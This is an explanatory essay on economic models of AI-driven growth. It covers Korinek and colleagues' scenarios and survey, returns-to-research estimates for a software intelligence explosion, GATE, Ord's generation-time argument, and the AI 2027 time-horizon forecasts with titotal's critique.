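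GDP growth accelerates because AI contributes so little at the start. The product m·d·a rises from 0.006 in mid-2026 to 0.24 by 2030. Korinek and colleagues end their scenario in 2030, largely because they leave out robots. If the same curves continued, the product's yearly increase would peak during 2030 and then shrink as m and d neared their ceilings.

Choosing a different shape for m would change little in the long run. If m grew exponentially from 14 percent in mid-2026 to 50 percent at the start of 2030, it would hit its ceiling before the end of that year. The gain per task has no ceiling, but weak links limit its effect. Suppose AI did 30 percent of the economy's tasks, as in the extreme scenario, and did them for nothing. With σ at 0.5, TFP would then be

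(1 − 0.6 × 0.30)^(−2) ≈ 1.49

times its level without AI. Even an infinite gain on these tasks would raise TFP by only about half.

That leaves research, which in this model responds weakly to AI. Research receives a fixed share of GDP, 3.5 percent in 2024 and 4.1 percent in 2030, whether or not AI arrives. AI therefore adds to research only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario the research budget ends up 0.28 higher in logarithms. Korinek and colleagues set the returns to research at 0.35, so if the increase lasted, the stock of ideas would eventually rise by

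0.28 × 0.35 ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percent. Most of that would take decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. More ideas do lead to more output and hence to more research, but this loop soon runs down. Doubling the stock of ideas roughly doubles output, while keeping ideas growing at the same rate then takes about seven times as much research.

Better ideas in the model also make people more productive, but they don't change which tasks AI can do or how well it does them. Korinek and colleagues say that the gains from recursive self-improvement are in effect "hard-coded" into a. This matters because Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the website that accompanies the paper, says the extreme scenario would likely require recursively self-improving AI. Anyone who expects recursive self-improvement has to decide separately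 how far it would raise m, d and a by 2030, and enter those numbers by hand.

The 0.6 percent figure is therefore not evidence that AI will do little for research. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect "likely a lower bound" because they leave out important feedback between research and automation. Two of them have modelled such feedback elsewhere. Charles Jones did so with Aghion, and Korinek did so in a 2026 paper with Davidson and others, in which automated research makes growth explosive.

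### What American adults expect

To compare the scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match skilled professionals at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

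Fifty-two percent of respondents expect AI to be able to run a small online business profitably without any employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expect it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, while 40 percent say it never will. The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030 but expects people to use it for only 40 percent of what it can do.

Korinek and colleagues then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 respondents who had answered every question. In the median result, GDP in 2030 is 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and grows by 5.3 percent a year, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results range from 3 to 19 percent. About 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic.

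The survey only weakly supports the substantial scenario, because respondents were not asked to forecast GDP and it is debatable how their answers should be converted into model inputs. The question about time saved covered tasks that suit today's AI, but Korinek and colleagues use the answers as the gain per task in 2030.

The estimate of m also depends on how the question is worded. Answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When the survey asked knowledge workers about their own working hours, the median answer was 27 percent. Using that figure would reduce m from 0.44 to 0.17. With the median answers for d and a, the product m·d·a would fall from 0.077 to 0.030, which is between the modest and substantial scenarios.

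### Objections to the model

Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, and Anthropic lists the criticisms that remain unresolved. It did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates what the data already show. Some doubted that jobs exposed to AI will shrink and said they might grow. Others noted that the model does not follow individual workers, so it captures the costs of job loss only roughly.

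Nolan points out that GDP in the model depends only on what the economy can produce, not on demand. If many knowledge workers lost their jobs, they would spend less and other firms might lay people off, which could make unemployment worse than in the extreme scenario. Several reviewers also noted that the model leaves out data centre construction, which adds to demand. These effects would move demand in opposite directions, and the model cannot show which is larger.

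Ben Moll, one of the reviewers, and his fellow economist Alex Imas have since argued that double-digit growth will not happen in the next decade. Nolan reports their calculation that the world would need to grow 16.6 percent a year to become ten times richer in 15 years, and that the same rate would make it a hundred times richer in 30. This is a good argument against extending such growth far into the future. It is weaker against the extreme scenario, in which growth reaches 15.4 percent only at the end and GDP in 2030 is 40 percent higher than in mid-2026.

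Moll also lists five conditions that would all have to hold for a growth explosion: automation spreads much faster than it has in the past, people keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, there is enough demand for the extra output, no major AI-related cyber incident occurs, and AI starts improving itself through automated research.

The extreme scenario depends on fast diffusion, and the model assumes that demand is sufficient and that no disaster occurs. The model produces a year of 15 percent growth even though people spend less on a task when its price falls. With σ at 0.5, halving the price of a task raises purchases by about 41 percent, so spending on it falls by about 29 percent.

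Moll suspects that AI insiders expect explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy, an error he says industry insiders also made during Germany's 2022 gas crisis. This is a reason to distrust AI insiders' views on how quickly other industries will adopt AI, though they may still know more than most people about how fast its capabilities are improving.

More than one reviewer raised the opposite concern, that Korinek and colleagues may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress itself.

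## The case that automated research makes growth superexponential

In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, AI adds to research only by making the economy richer. Economists who take superexponential growth seriously consider what happens if AI does the research itself. Most of them use the same standard equation for how research produces technology, and much of their argument depends on whether a ratio in it, the returns to research, is above or below one.

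### From human researchers to AI researchers

The research equation is

dA/dt = ν·R^λ·A^φ

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and ν is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the rate of discovery. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects further discovery. (It is the whole exponent on A, whereas in Aghion and colleagues' version φ was the excess over one.) If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers raises technology by a smaller percentage each year.

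Dividing by A gives the growth rate, ν·R^λ·A^(φ−1). It stays constant only if growth in research effort makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If research effort grows at a rate n, technology settles at

g = n·λ/(1 − φ)

The ratio λ/(1 − φ) is the returns to research, r. When cumulative research effort doubles, technology doubles r times. As long as people do the research, n depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and technology grows at a steady rate at best.

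If AI does the research, R depends on A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step that recent models share. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the research it does per unit of computing power, and let C be the stock of computing power. Then R = C·A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting gives

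dA/dt = ν·C^λ·A^(λ+φ)

This is the general growth equation a·x^(1+b) with b = λ + φ − 1. Growth is superexponential when b is above zero, or equivalently when r is above one, even if C stays constant. Researchers call this kind of acceleration, driven by better software on a fixed stock of chips, a software intelligence explosion.

The AI workforce could be very large from the start. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These companies now employ thousands. The larger workforce would speed up research at once, but in this equation r determines whether the pace then keeps rising or falls back.

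### How far above one the returns need to be

Bloom and colleagues estimate 1 − φ at 3.1 for the American economy as a whole, which implies an r of about 0.32 if λ is 1. At that value, ideas alone cannot produce explosive growth. Even if machines did all the research, each doubling of technology would take more than four times as long as the one before.

AI software may be different, but the size of r matters as well as whether it is above or below one. The table below applies the equation with λ set to 1 and computing power held fixed. In the last column, efficiency starts out growing about two and a half times a year, the rate in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

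| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Rise in efficiency before progress is ten times as fast | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 4.3 | never | never |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | about 10^15-fold | 15 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | a million-fold | 5.9 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | about 130-fold | 2.1 |

With r at 1.07, growth is technically superexponential, but software would have to become about 10^15 times as efficient before progress was ten times as fast, and it may well reach its limits first. For comparison, a study of AI algorithms by Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounts for an efficiency gain of about 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. With r at 1.9, progress would become ten times as fast after a much smaller gain in efficiency.

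Chan and colleagues estimate that, for values of r between 1.2 and 1.9, it would take about 1.5 years to reach the point where a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks, if no other bottleneck appears. Under the simple equation, this can happen that quickly only if efficiency is initially growing by a factor of more than 2.5 a year.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers estimate r from a period in which people still did nearly all the work. It is then the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli puts the first at 0.92 a year in logarithms and the second at 0.86, so

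r = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The estimates below, which Tadepalli collected, follow the same idea with different data.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
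| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

All the estimates are well above Bloom and colleagues' 0.32, and most of the central values are above 1. But four of the five ranges include 1, so it is unclear from the data whether software research would accelerate.

The inputs are also weak. Tadepalli's figure for efficiency pools four estimates. One, 1.17 a year, is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Another comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old AI designs with and without particular inventions. They found most of the gain came from inventions whose benefit depends on the scale of computation. The part independent of scale was only 0.09 a year, and using that figure alone would put r at about 0.1.

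Research effort is also hard to measure. The usual stand-in is the number of staff at AI companies, which has more than doubled each year since late 2022. The price data cover April 2024 to November 2025, so the two parts of the ratio cover different periods. Headcount also leaves out the growing computing power that researchers use for experiments. If that computing power produced some of the past gains, the returns to research labour alone are lower than these estimates imply.

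Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that efficiency on a fixed test understates progress because it leaves out the new abilities that research gives AI. After adjusting upward for these abilities and downward for limited computing power, Forethought estimates about a 50 percent chance that software research alone would accelerate, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

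### Research sectors that feed one another

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with several research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better chips run more automated researchers, which improve both software and chips. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. The model also has an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas, even if feedback from software research alone is not.

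A simplified case shows how the loops add up. Suppose every sector draws on one pool of AI labour, equal to software efficiency times chip quality times the number of chips, and a fixed share of output is spent on chips. Let f be the share of a sector's research that AI does, and Φ the share of ordinary production that AI does.

If the pool grows by 1 percent, research effort in software grows by f percent and software eventually improves by f·r percent. The same goes for chip technology and for technology in the rest of the economy. Output rises by the improvement in the rest of the economy's technology, plus Φ percent because AI also does ordinary work. Better software, better chips and more output all enlarge the pool again, so growth explodes if

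f₁·r₁ + f₂·r₂ + f₃·r₃ + Φ > 1

where 1 stands for software, 2 for chip technology and 3 for all other technology. The first two terms make up the technological loop and the last two the economic loop. If AI does all software research and nothing else, the condition is the familiar one that r₁ exceeds one. Without the first two terms, it becomes Korinek and Suh's condition. If each pair of sectors has its own links, a matrix takes the place of the sum, and growth explodes if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above one.

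A small amount of automation elsewhere can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose r is 0.8 in software, so that software research alone would slow down. Forethought puts r at about 5 for chip technology, counting every input to chip research. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of everything else, the sum is

0.8 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.32 + 0.05 ≈ 1.12

and growth explodes. Most of the help comes from chips, where past returns have been high. If r in software were 0.6, the sum would be about 0.92 and growth would not explode. Ordinary capital, which this version leaves out, would strengthen the economic loop.

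Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, with values based on recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in the other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The full automation of software research is an assumption, and the simulation does not predict when it will happen.

The six-year figure also depends on the returns in each sector and on how fast AI was improving at the start. With software alone, λ at 1 and efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, the singularity is about 2 years away if r is 1.9 and about 17 years away if r is 1.07. Links to other sectors make the result less dependent on r in software, but they add more parameters that nobody has measured well.

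Research tasks that are hard to automate could also prevent superexponential growth by slowing research as a whole. Davidson and colleagues find that these bottlenecks do not prevent it if task automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Korinek, agree that this is possible in principle but note that there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how tightly those tasks would constrain progress.

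A year earlier, Forethought applied the same adding-up rule to loops in software, chip technology and chip production. It gave chip technology about a 65 percent chance of sustaining acceleration on its own, and chip production about 80 percent, since robots that build chip factories could also build more robots. With all three loops running, it put the chance at about 90 percent. Forethought itself calls the note rough, but these estimates help explain why people who doubt a software explosion may still expect a slower one that includes hardware.

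### Investment, computing power and automation in GATE

Korinek and colleagues assume a speed of automation, whereas *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) makes it depend on investment. In *GATE*, a planner maximizes the value of total consumption over time by dividing the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research into hardware and software.

Money first buys effective computing power, which is the number of operations chips perform, adjusted for how much useful work the software gets out of each operation. At the time of the paper, a leading AI chip cost about $30,000, so a dollar bought roughly 10^18 operations a year. Hardware and software both improve according to a version of the research equation in which R is spending. A software improvement raises the value of every chip already installed, while a hardware improvement benefits only new chips.

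The planner then divides effective computing power between training AI and running it. The size of the largest training run so far determines which tasks AI can do, and the computing power left for running AI determines how many "digital workers" can do them. More computing power for one can partly make up for less for the other. An AI given a hundred times as much computing power to work on a task may do as well as one trained with ten to a hundred times as much, but beyond a certain point only more training helps.

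In *GATE*, output rises as AI takes over more tasks, and the planner invests part of the increase in more chips and research. Growth accelerates when each round of investment pays for a larger one. This is mainly the economic loop, because research in the model depends on spending and the equations have no separate term for AI systems as researchers.

Several frictions limit this growth. Each chip costs more when the economy tries to add chips faster, because factories and supply chains take time to expand. Chips also wear out, waste heat limits how much computation the planet can support, and hardware and software approach physical limits to their efficiency. Users of the online version can change most of these settings.

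One setting is how much computing power full automation requires. Nobody knows this number, and a low value produces rapid automation as long as the planner finds it worthwhile to invest. In the basic version, the planner also knows in advance how much computing power each level of automation takes, so it invests more confidently than real companies can. Epoch AI offers an optional version that includes this uncertainty, which tends to reduce investment. *GATE* also leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI and shortages of training data.

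Despite these gaps, *GATE* can show how expectations of automation affect its speed, which a model with fixed inputs cannot. If investors expect AI to do most work soon, they have reason to build the chips that would make it happen.

### Why acceleration need not end in a singularity

In the research equation, any r above one leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this follows from two simplifications, using a power of A and treating improvement as continuous.

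Suppose growth follows a more general rule, dA/dt = h(A). The time it takes to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/h(A), from the starting level to infinity

The integral is finite if h(A) is A² and infinite if h(A) is A·log(A). Aghion and colleagues call the second case a Type I explosion. Ord thinks the second form is plausible if, for example, each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers because they learn from one another. He adds that the range of such functions is narrow, and that duplicated work or new ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth outside that range.

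Ord's more important point is that real AI systems improve in steps rather than continuously, since someone has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can help build the next. He calls the length of a step the generation time. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, continuous growth makes A infinite after one year. Applying the same rule in one-year steps gives 2 after the first year, then 6, 42 and 1,806 in the following years. This is still far faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite.

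A singularity requires infinitely many steps in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink quickly towards zero. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave the example of AI researchers designing faster computers. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each doubling halves the time to the next, infinitely many doublings take four years in total. If generation time has a minimum, however short, no singularity can occur, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

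Ord considers a minimum generation time very likely. He sketches a path in which AI progress is exponential at first, accelerates as machines take over research and generations get shorter, settles at a much faster exponential rate once generations cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off. If each generation took three months and doubled efficiency, efficiency would rise 16-fold every year. Progress could keep accelerating even with a fixed generation time if each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

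This weakens any forecast that depends on a singularity date, including Davidson and colleagues' forecast of six years, but it does not make the acceleration before that date less likely. Ord himself points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

His results also imply that an estimate of r above one today is evidence for an explosion but cannot confirm it. Whether growth explodes depends on returns over the whole future path.

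### Efficiency and capability

Another weakness of the step R = C·A is that it implies enough poor researchers can equal one excellent researcher. Tadepalli observes that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore breaks research into tasks. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. Because σ is below one, the tasks that only people can do limit total research output. With σ at 0.5 and 90 percent of tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output to at most a hundred times what people would achieve alone.

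If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold back research. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks, and its total stays the same. An explosion therefore needs both of these to hold:

efficiency growth / research growth > 1

decline in the human share of tasks / ((1 − σ) × research growth) > 1

where each growth rate or decline is a proportional rate per year. The left side of the first condition is the r of the simpler models, which Tadepalli estimates at 1.07.

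For the second, he uses METR's time horizon, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and an earlier study attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software. From the lengths of 96 METR test tasks, he estimates that each doubling removes about 60 percent of the work that only people could do. With σ at 0.61, the capability ratio is about 3.5. Even with σ at zero, where human tasks constrain research most tightly, it would be about 1.35.

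To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli randomly drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of the draws, the capability condition in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. A more robust result is that efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80 percent of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

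The capability ratio may be less reliable than it looks. METR's tasks come from software and research work, but AI companies may have a larger share of very long or poorly defined tasks. The method also treats AI as able to do every task shorter than its time horizon, although it succeeds only half the time on tasks of that length. On the other hand, Tadepalli's model never lets AI take over the last human tasks, so we can learn little from it about a world in which research is fully automated.

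### Computing power as a limit on research

None of these estimates fully deals with the most common objection to a software explosion, which is that AI research needs experiments and experiments need chips. If a million AI researchers shared today's computing power, most of them would be waiting to test their ideas. Tadepalli counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power their experiments use.

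The outcome again depends on substitution. If careful thought can replace experiments, extra researchers could learn more from the same chips; otherwise, progress depends on the supply of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and computing power and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, the two are strong substitutes. The second allows for the fact that experiments may have to be close in size to the largest AI systems, and its σ is near zero, which means more labour is almost no use without more chips.

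Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a report for Forethought, reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Efficiency gains have had this effect in the past, so the number of experiments could keep rising on a fixed stock of chips.

The reply works for experiments of a fixed size. But suppose a company must run tests one tenth the size of its largest training run to learn what it needs. Each test then needs a tenth of the chips used for that run. More efficient software makes both the test and the full system more capable, but the company can run no more tests than before. Whether a software explosion is possible may therefore depend on how well small experiments predict results at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small systems, and AI researchers might get better at it. But Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and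 say that more data are needed.

Training time is a related limit, because the largest training runs can take three months or more and adding researchers does not shorten them. More efficient training would shorten them, and companies can also keep improving an existing system instead of training a new one from scratch. There is no direct evidence of how much either could reduce the delay. If they reduced it only a little, Ord's minimum generation time would apply, and progress could settle at a fast exponential rate.

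Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues project that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI can instead learn from its own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. This is partly true of AI research, where an AI can change a training method and measure the result. In biology, feedback often has to come from slower and more expensive experiments.

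METR (2026) considers limits on data, training and experiments, among others, in a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by two of its researchers and seven economists. It does not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The largest unknown in the paper is how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains inside AI companies have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting closer.

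If chips turn out to be the limit, automated research could still accelerate growth through better chip designs and more chip factories. That would take longer, because new software can be used almost immediately, while new hardware usually requires years of construction and manufacturing.

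## Forecasts that assume each doubling of AI ability comes faster

Davidson, Korinek and other economists derive acceleration from the returns to research. Some forecasters instead assume that each doubling of AI ability takes less time than the one before. The best-known of these work at the AI Futures Project, the small research organisation that published *AI 2027*. They mainly forecast AI development, but their latest update also covers the date when AI could do all white-collar work.

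### The AI 2027 timelines model

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". They define this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and is efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5 percent of its computing power.

The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizon. They use the horizon for an 80 percent success rate and assume that it was doubling every 4.5 months. In early 2025 it was 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten work years of 2,000 hours each, because real projects are messier than METR's test tasks. Jurkovic's estimate was about six weeks.

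Lifland then gave a 45 percent probability to constant doubling times, 45 percent to doublings that each take 10 percent less time than the last, and 10 percent to doublings that each take 10 percent more. Jurkovic gave the same three cases 50, 40 and 10 percent.

They had two reasons for taking shrinking doubling times seriously. The horizon had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months since 2019 as a whole, although the recent figure came from only a few AI models. They also thought that a person needs fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day tasks.

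These shapes describe the trend before AI helps with research. Lifland and Jurkovic added that help separately, as a multiplier on the speed of algorithmic progress. In Lifland's version, the multiplier rises from about 1.1 to 8.5 by the time the superhuman coder arrives. Progress therefore accelerates even in the runs they call exponential.

Their second method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on a set of eight-hour research tasks. It then adds time for each remaining gap, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. The shape of the trend matters less here because fewer doublings of the horizon remain. Lifland gave more weight to this method, which put his median a year later, in 2028.

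### How shrinking doublings change a forecast

Here is an illustration with round numbers. An AI has a time horizon of one hour, and the next doubling takes four months. If each doubling takes d times as long as the last, the time needed for n doublings is

T(n) = T₀·(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

where T₀ is the length of the first doubling. When d is 1, the formula reduces to n·T₀. When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into a time of T₀/(1 − d). With d at 0.9, that is 40 months. The table shows how many months the AI needs to reach each horizon.

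| Time horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| 1 work week | 17 | 21 | 26 |
| 1 work year | 27 | 44 | 74 |
| 10 work years | 31 | 57 | 116 |
| 1,000 work years | 36 | 84 | 254 |
| Infinite | 40 | never | never |

A work year is 11 doublings away. The three paths differ by only a month or two in the first year, but the fastest reaches a work year almost four years before the slowest.

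In the general growth equation, b is the base-2 logarithm of 1/d, which is about 0.15 for the first column. With Roodman's estimate of b = 0.55 for world output, each doubling would take 32 percent less time than the last.

Small changes in d shift the date of the singularity substantially. The horizon would become infinite in month 80 if each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, but in month 20 if each took 20 percent less.

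With the AI 2027 inputs, reaching Lifland's requirement of ten work years takes 73 months from March 2025 if the doubling time stays constant, and 37 months if each doubling is faster than the last. Jurkovic's lower requirement narrows the gap, with times of 45 and 29 months. Automated research shortens all of these times. With that effect included and Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 if doublings get faster and in September 2028 if they don't.

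### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced this method with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Like *GATE*, the new model measures progress in effective compute, which counts both chips and better software. It first uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. It then simulates how quickly a company reaches that amount, given its chips, staff and help from AI.

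The parameter d is now called the "doubling difficulty growth factor", and it applies to effective compute rather than to time. If the next doubling of the horizon takes τ orders of magnitude of effective compute, the one after takes d·τ, then d²·τ. At Lifland's median of d = 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite after τ/0.08, or 12.5τ, orders of magnitude. Because d doesn't apply to time, a slowdown in chip supply can make successive doublings take longer even when d is below 1.

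Changing the parameter that controls whether each doubling comes faster can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, got a smaller shift with his own settings, moving his date from 2029 to 2034 when he assumed a purely exponential trend.

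One reason for the difference is the horizon each forecaster requires. Lifland's estimate in December was about 125 work years and Kokotajlo's was 3. A longer horizon takes more doublings to reach, so shortening them saves more time. With the four-month doublings of the illustration, lowering d from 1 to 0.92 brings forward a horizon of three work years by 18 months and one of 125 work years by 33 months.

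METR also objects that the model has 33 parameters, compared with 8 in its own alternative, which makes the larger model harder to understand and easier to overfit. The date in the alternative's title, 2032, falls within the range the larger model can produce when only d changes, so that date doesn't determine which value of d is right.

After the Automated Coder, the forecast depends on research taste, meaning how well an AI chooses experiments and learns from them, rather than on the time horizon. Progress accelerates if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027*, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if only taste improves. Doublings still got faster in 38 percent of his simulations.

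### Must the time horizon reach infinity?

The main argument for shrinking doubling times is that an exponential trend can't lead to an AI that beats people at tasks of every length. Such an AI would have an infinite time horizon, and an exponential curve is finite at every date. If such an AI arrives on some date, the horizon must therefore have grown faster than exponentially before then. Lifland notes in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, written in late 2025, that METR's researchers made this argument when they introduced the time horizon measure.

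Kokotajlo has a toy model of how this could happen without any sudden jump. A person's progress on a task is a straight line that rises with every hour of work. The AI's line starts higher, because the AI knows more, but climbs more slowly. The AI is ahead on short tasks and the person on long ones, and the time horizon is where the lines cross:

H = k/(h − a)

Here k is the AI's head start, h is the person's progress per hour and a is the AI's. With k and h both equal to 1, the horizon is 2 hours when a is 0.5, 4 hours when a is 0.75 and 8 hours when a is 0.875. If a rises from 0.5 by 0.1 per year, the first doubling takes 2.5 years and the second takes 1.25. The horizon becomes infinite after five years, when the AI works only as fast as the person.

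The time horizon can therefore become infinite even if the AI improves steadily, because the horizon is measured in human working time. Lifland accepts this and expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, even as the time horizon rises sharply.

On the AI Futures Project's blog, a physicist reader objected to the straight lines. In tests, AI performance usually rises with the logarithm of the computation spent on a problem and eventually reaches a ceiling. He thinks any finite mind has such a ceiling, so the horizon would stay finite however good the AI became.

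Lifland and Jurkovic raised a related doubt in April 2025. METR grades an AI on whether it succeeds, without comparing its success rate to a person's. If success keeps getting rarer as tasks get longer, even a superhuman AI will have a horizon beyond which it fails too often.

Lifland later answered this with a thought experiment. A human coder running 100 times as fast could make 100 attempts at a task in the time allowed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability

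1 − (1 − p)^100

which is above 80 percent whenever p is above 1.6 percent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the coder can tell which one worked. Lifland considers an infinite horizon substantially more likely than a very long finite one, but he does not rule out the finite case.

Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, growth could stay exponential for years and become faster than exponential only near the end. Lifland expects the change to become noticeable at tasks that take weeks to months, where planning and correcting mistakes matter more than specialised knowledge, and where getting better at one long task helps with most others. His guesses about how much harder some jumps are than others imply a d of about 0.93 between hours and weeks and about 0.7 between weeks and years. By these estimates, a constant d of 0.9 places the acceleration too early.

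According to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doublings have already started coming faster for software tasks that a computer can easily check. On these tasks, an AI can keep finding and fixing its own errors, so a longer task mostly needs more rounds of the same process. This is a reason to expect doubling times to shrink wherever checking is easy. On many other tasks, according to the post, poor judgment and unnoticed mistakes still limit AI.

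The physicist on the blog also questioned whether it matters if AI ability reaches infinity. A software engineer who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time on engineering does about ten work years of it. An AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks would do more than any one person could in a career. Chess programs passed the best human players long ago and kept improving at about the same rate, and their ratings are still finite.

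This reply weakens the case for shrinking doublings but does not rule out early dates. In the illustration, the horizon reaches ten work years in month 57 with constant doublings and in month 31 with shrinking ones. If a one-month horizon is enough, as the physicist suspects it might be, the gap between the two dates is only about eight months. The AI Futures Project is unsure what the right threshold is and doubts that any finite horizon clearly corresponds to an Automated Coder.

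### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism of the AI 2027 model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. His first objection is that the curve makes the horizon infinite after T₀/(1 − d), which is 45 months with the median inputs, however capable AI is at the start. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulated median date for the superhuman coder moved only to 2035.

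Lifland replied that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as the horizon grows, an AI with a much shorter horizon must also have a much longer doubling time. An AI with a one-millisecond horizon would then need about three years for its next doubling instead of 4.5 months. This answers the objection about nanoseconds, but the singularity date still depends entirely on estimates of the present doubling time and d. Lifland and Jurkovic initially fixed d at 0.9 in every superexponential run, and Lifland added uncertainty about it in May 2025.

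titotal's second objection was that the model fitted the past badly. Run backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3 to 30 percent. Much of this came from an error in the code. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the multiplier on research should have been 1.87 with Lifland's numbers, but the program used 3.06. Correcting it moved the median by about nine months and made the superexponential curve fit the past much better. Lifland calls the improved fit lucky, since nobody had checked it before publication.

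His third objection is harder to answer. He fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. In one, each doubling takes 8.4 percent less time than the last. In the other, the growth rate rises steadily but never becomes infinite. The two fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives one of a few months.

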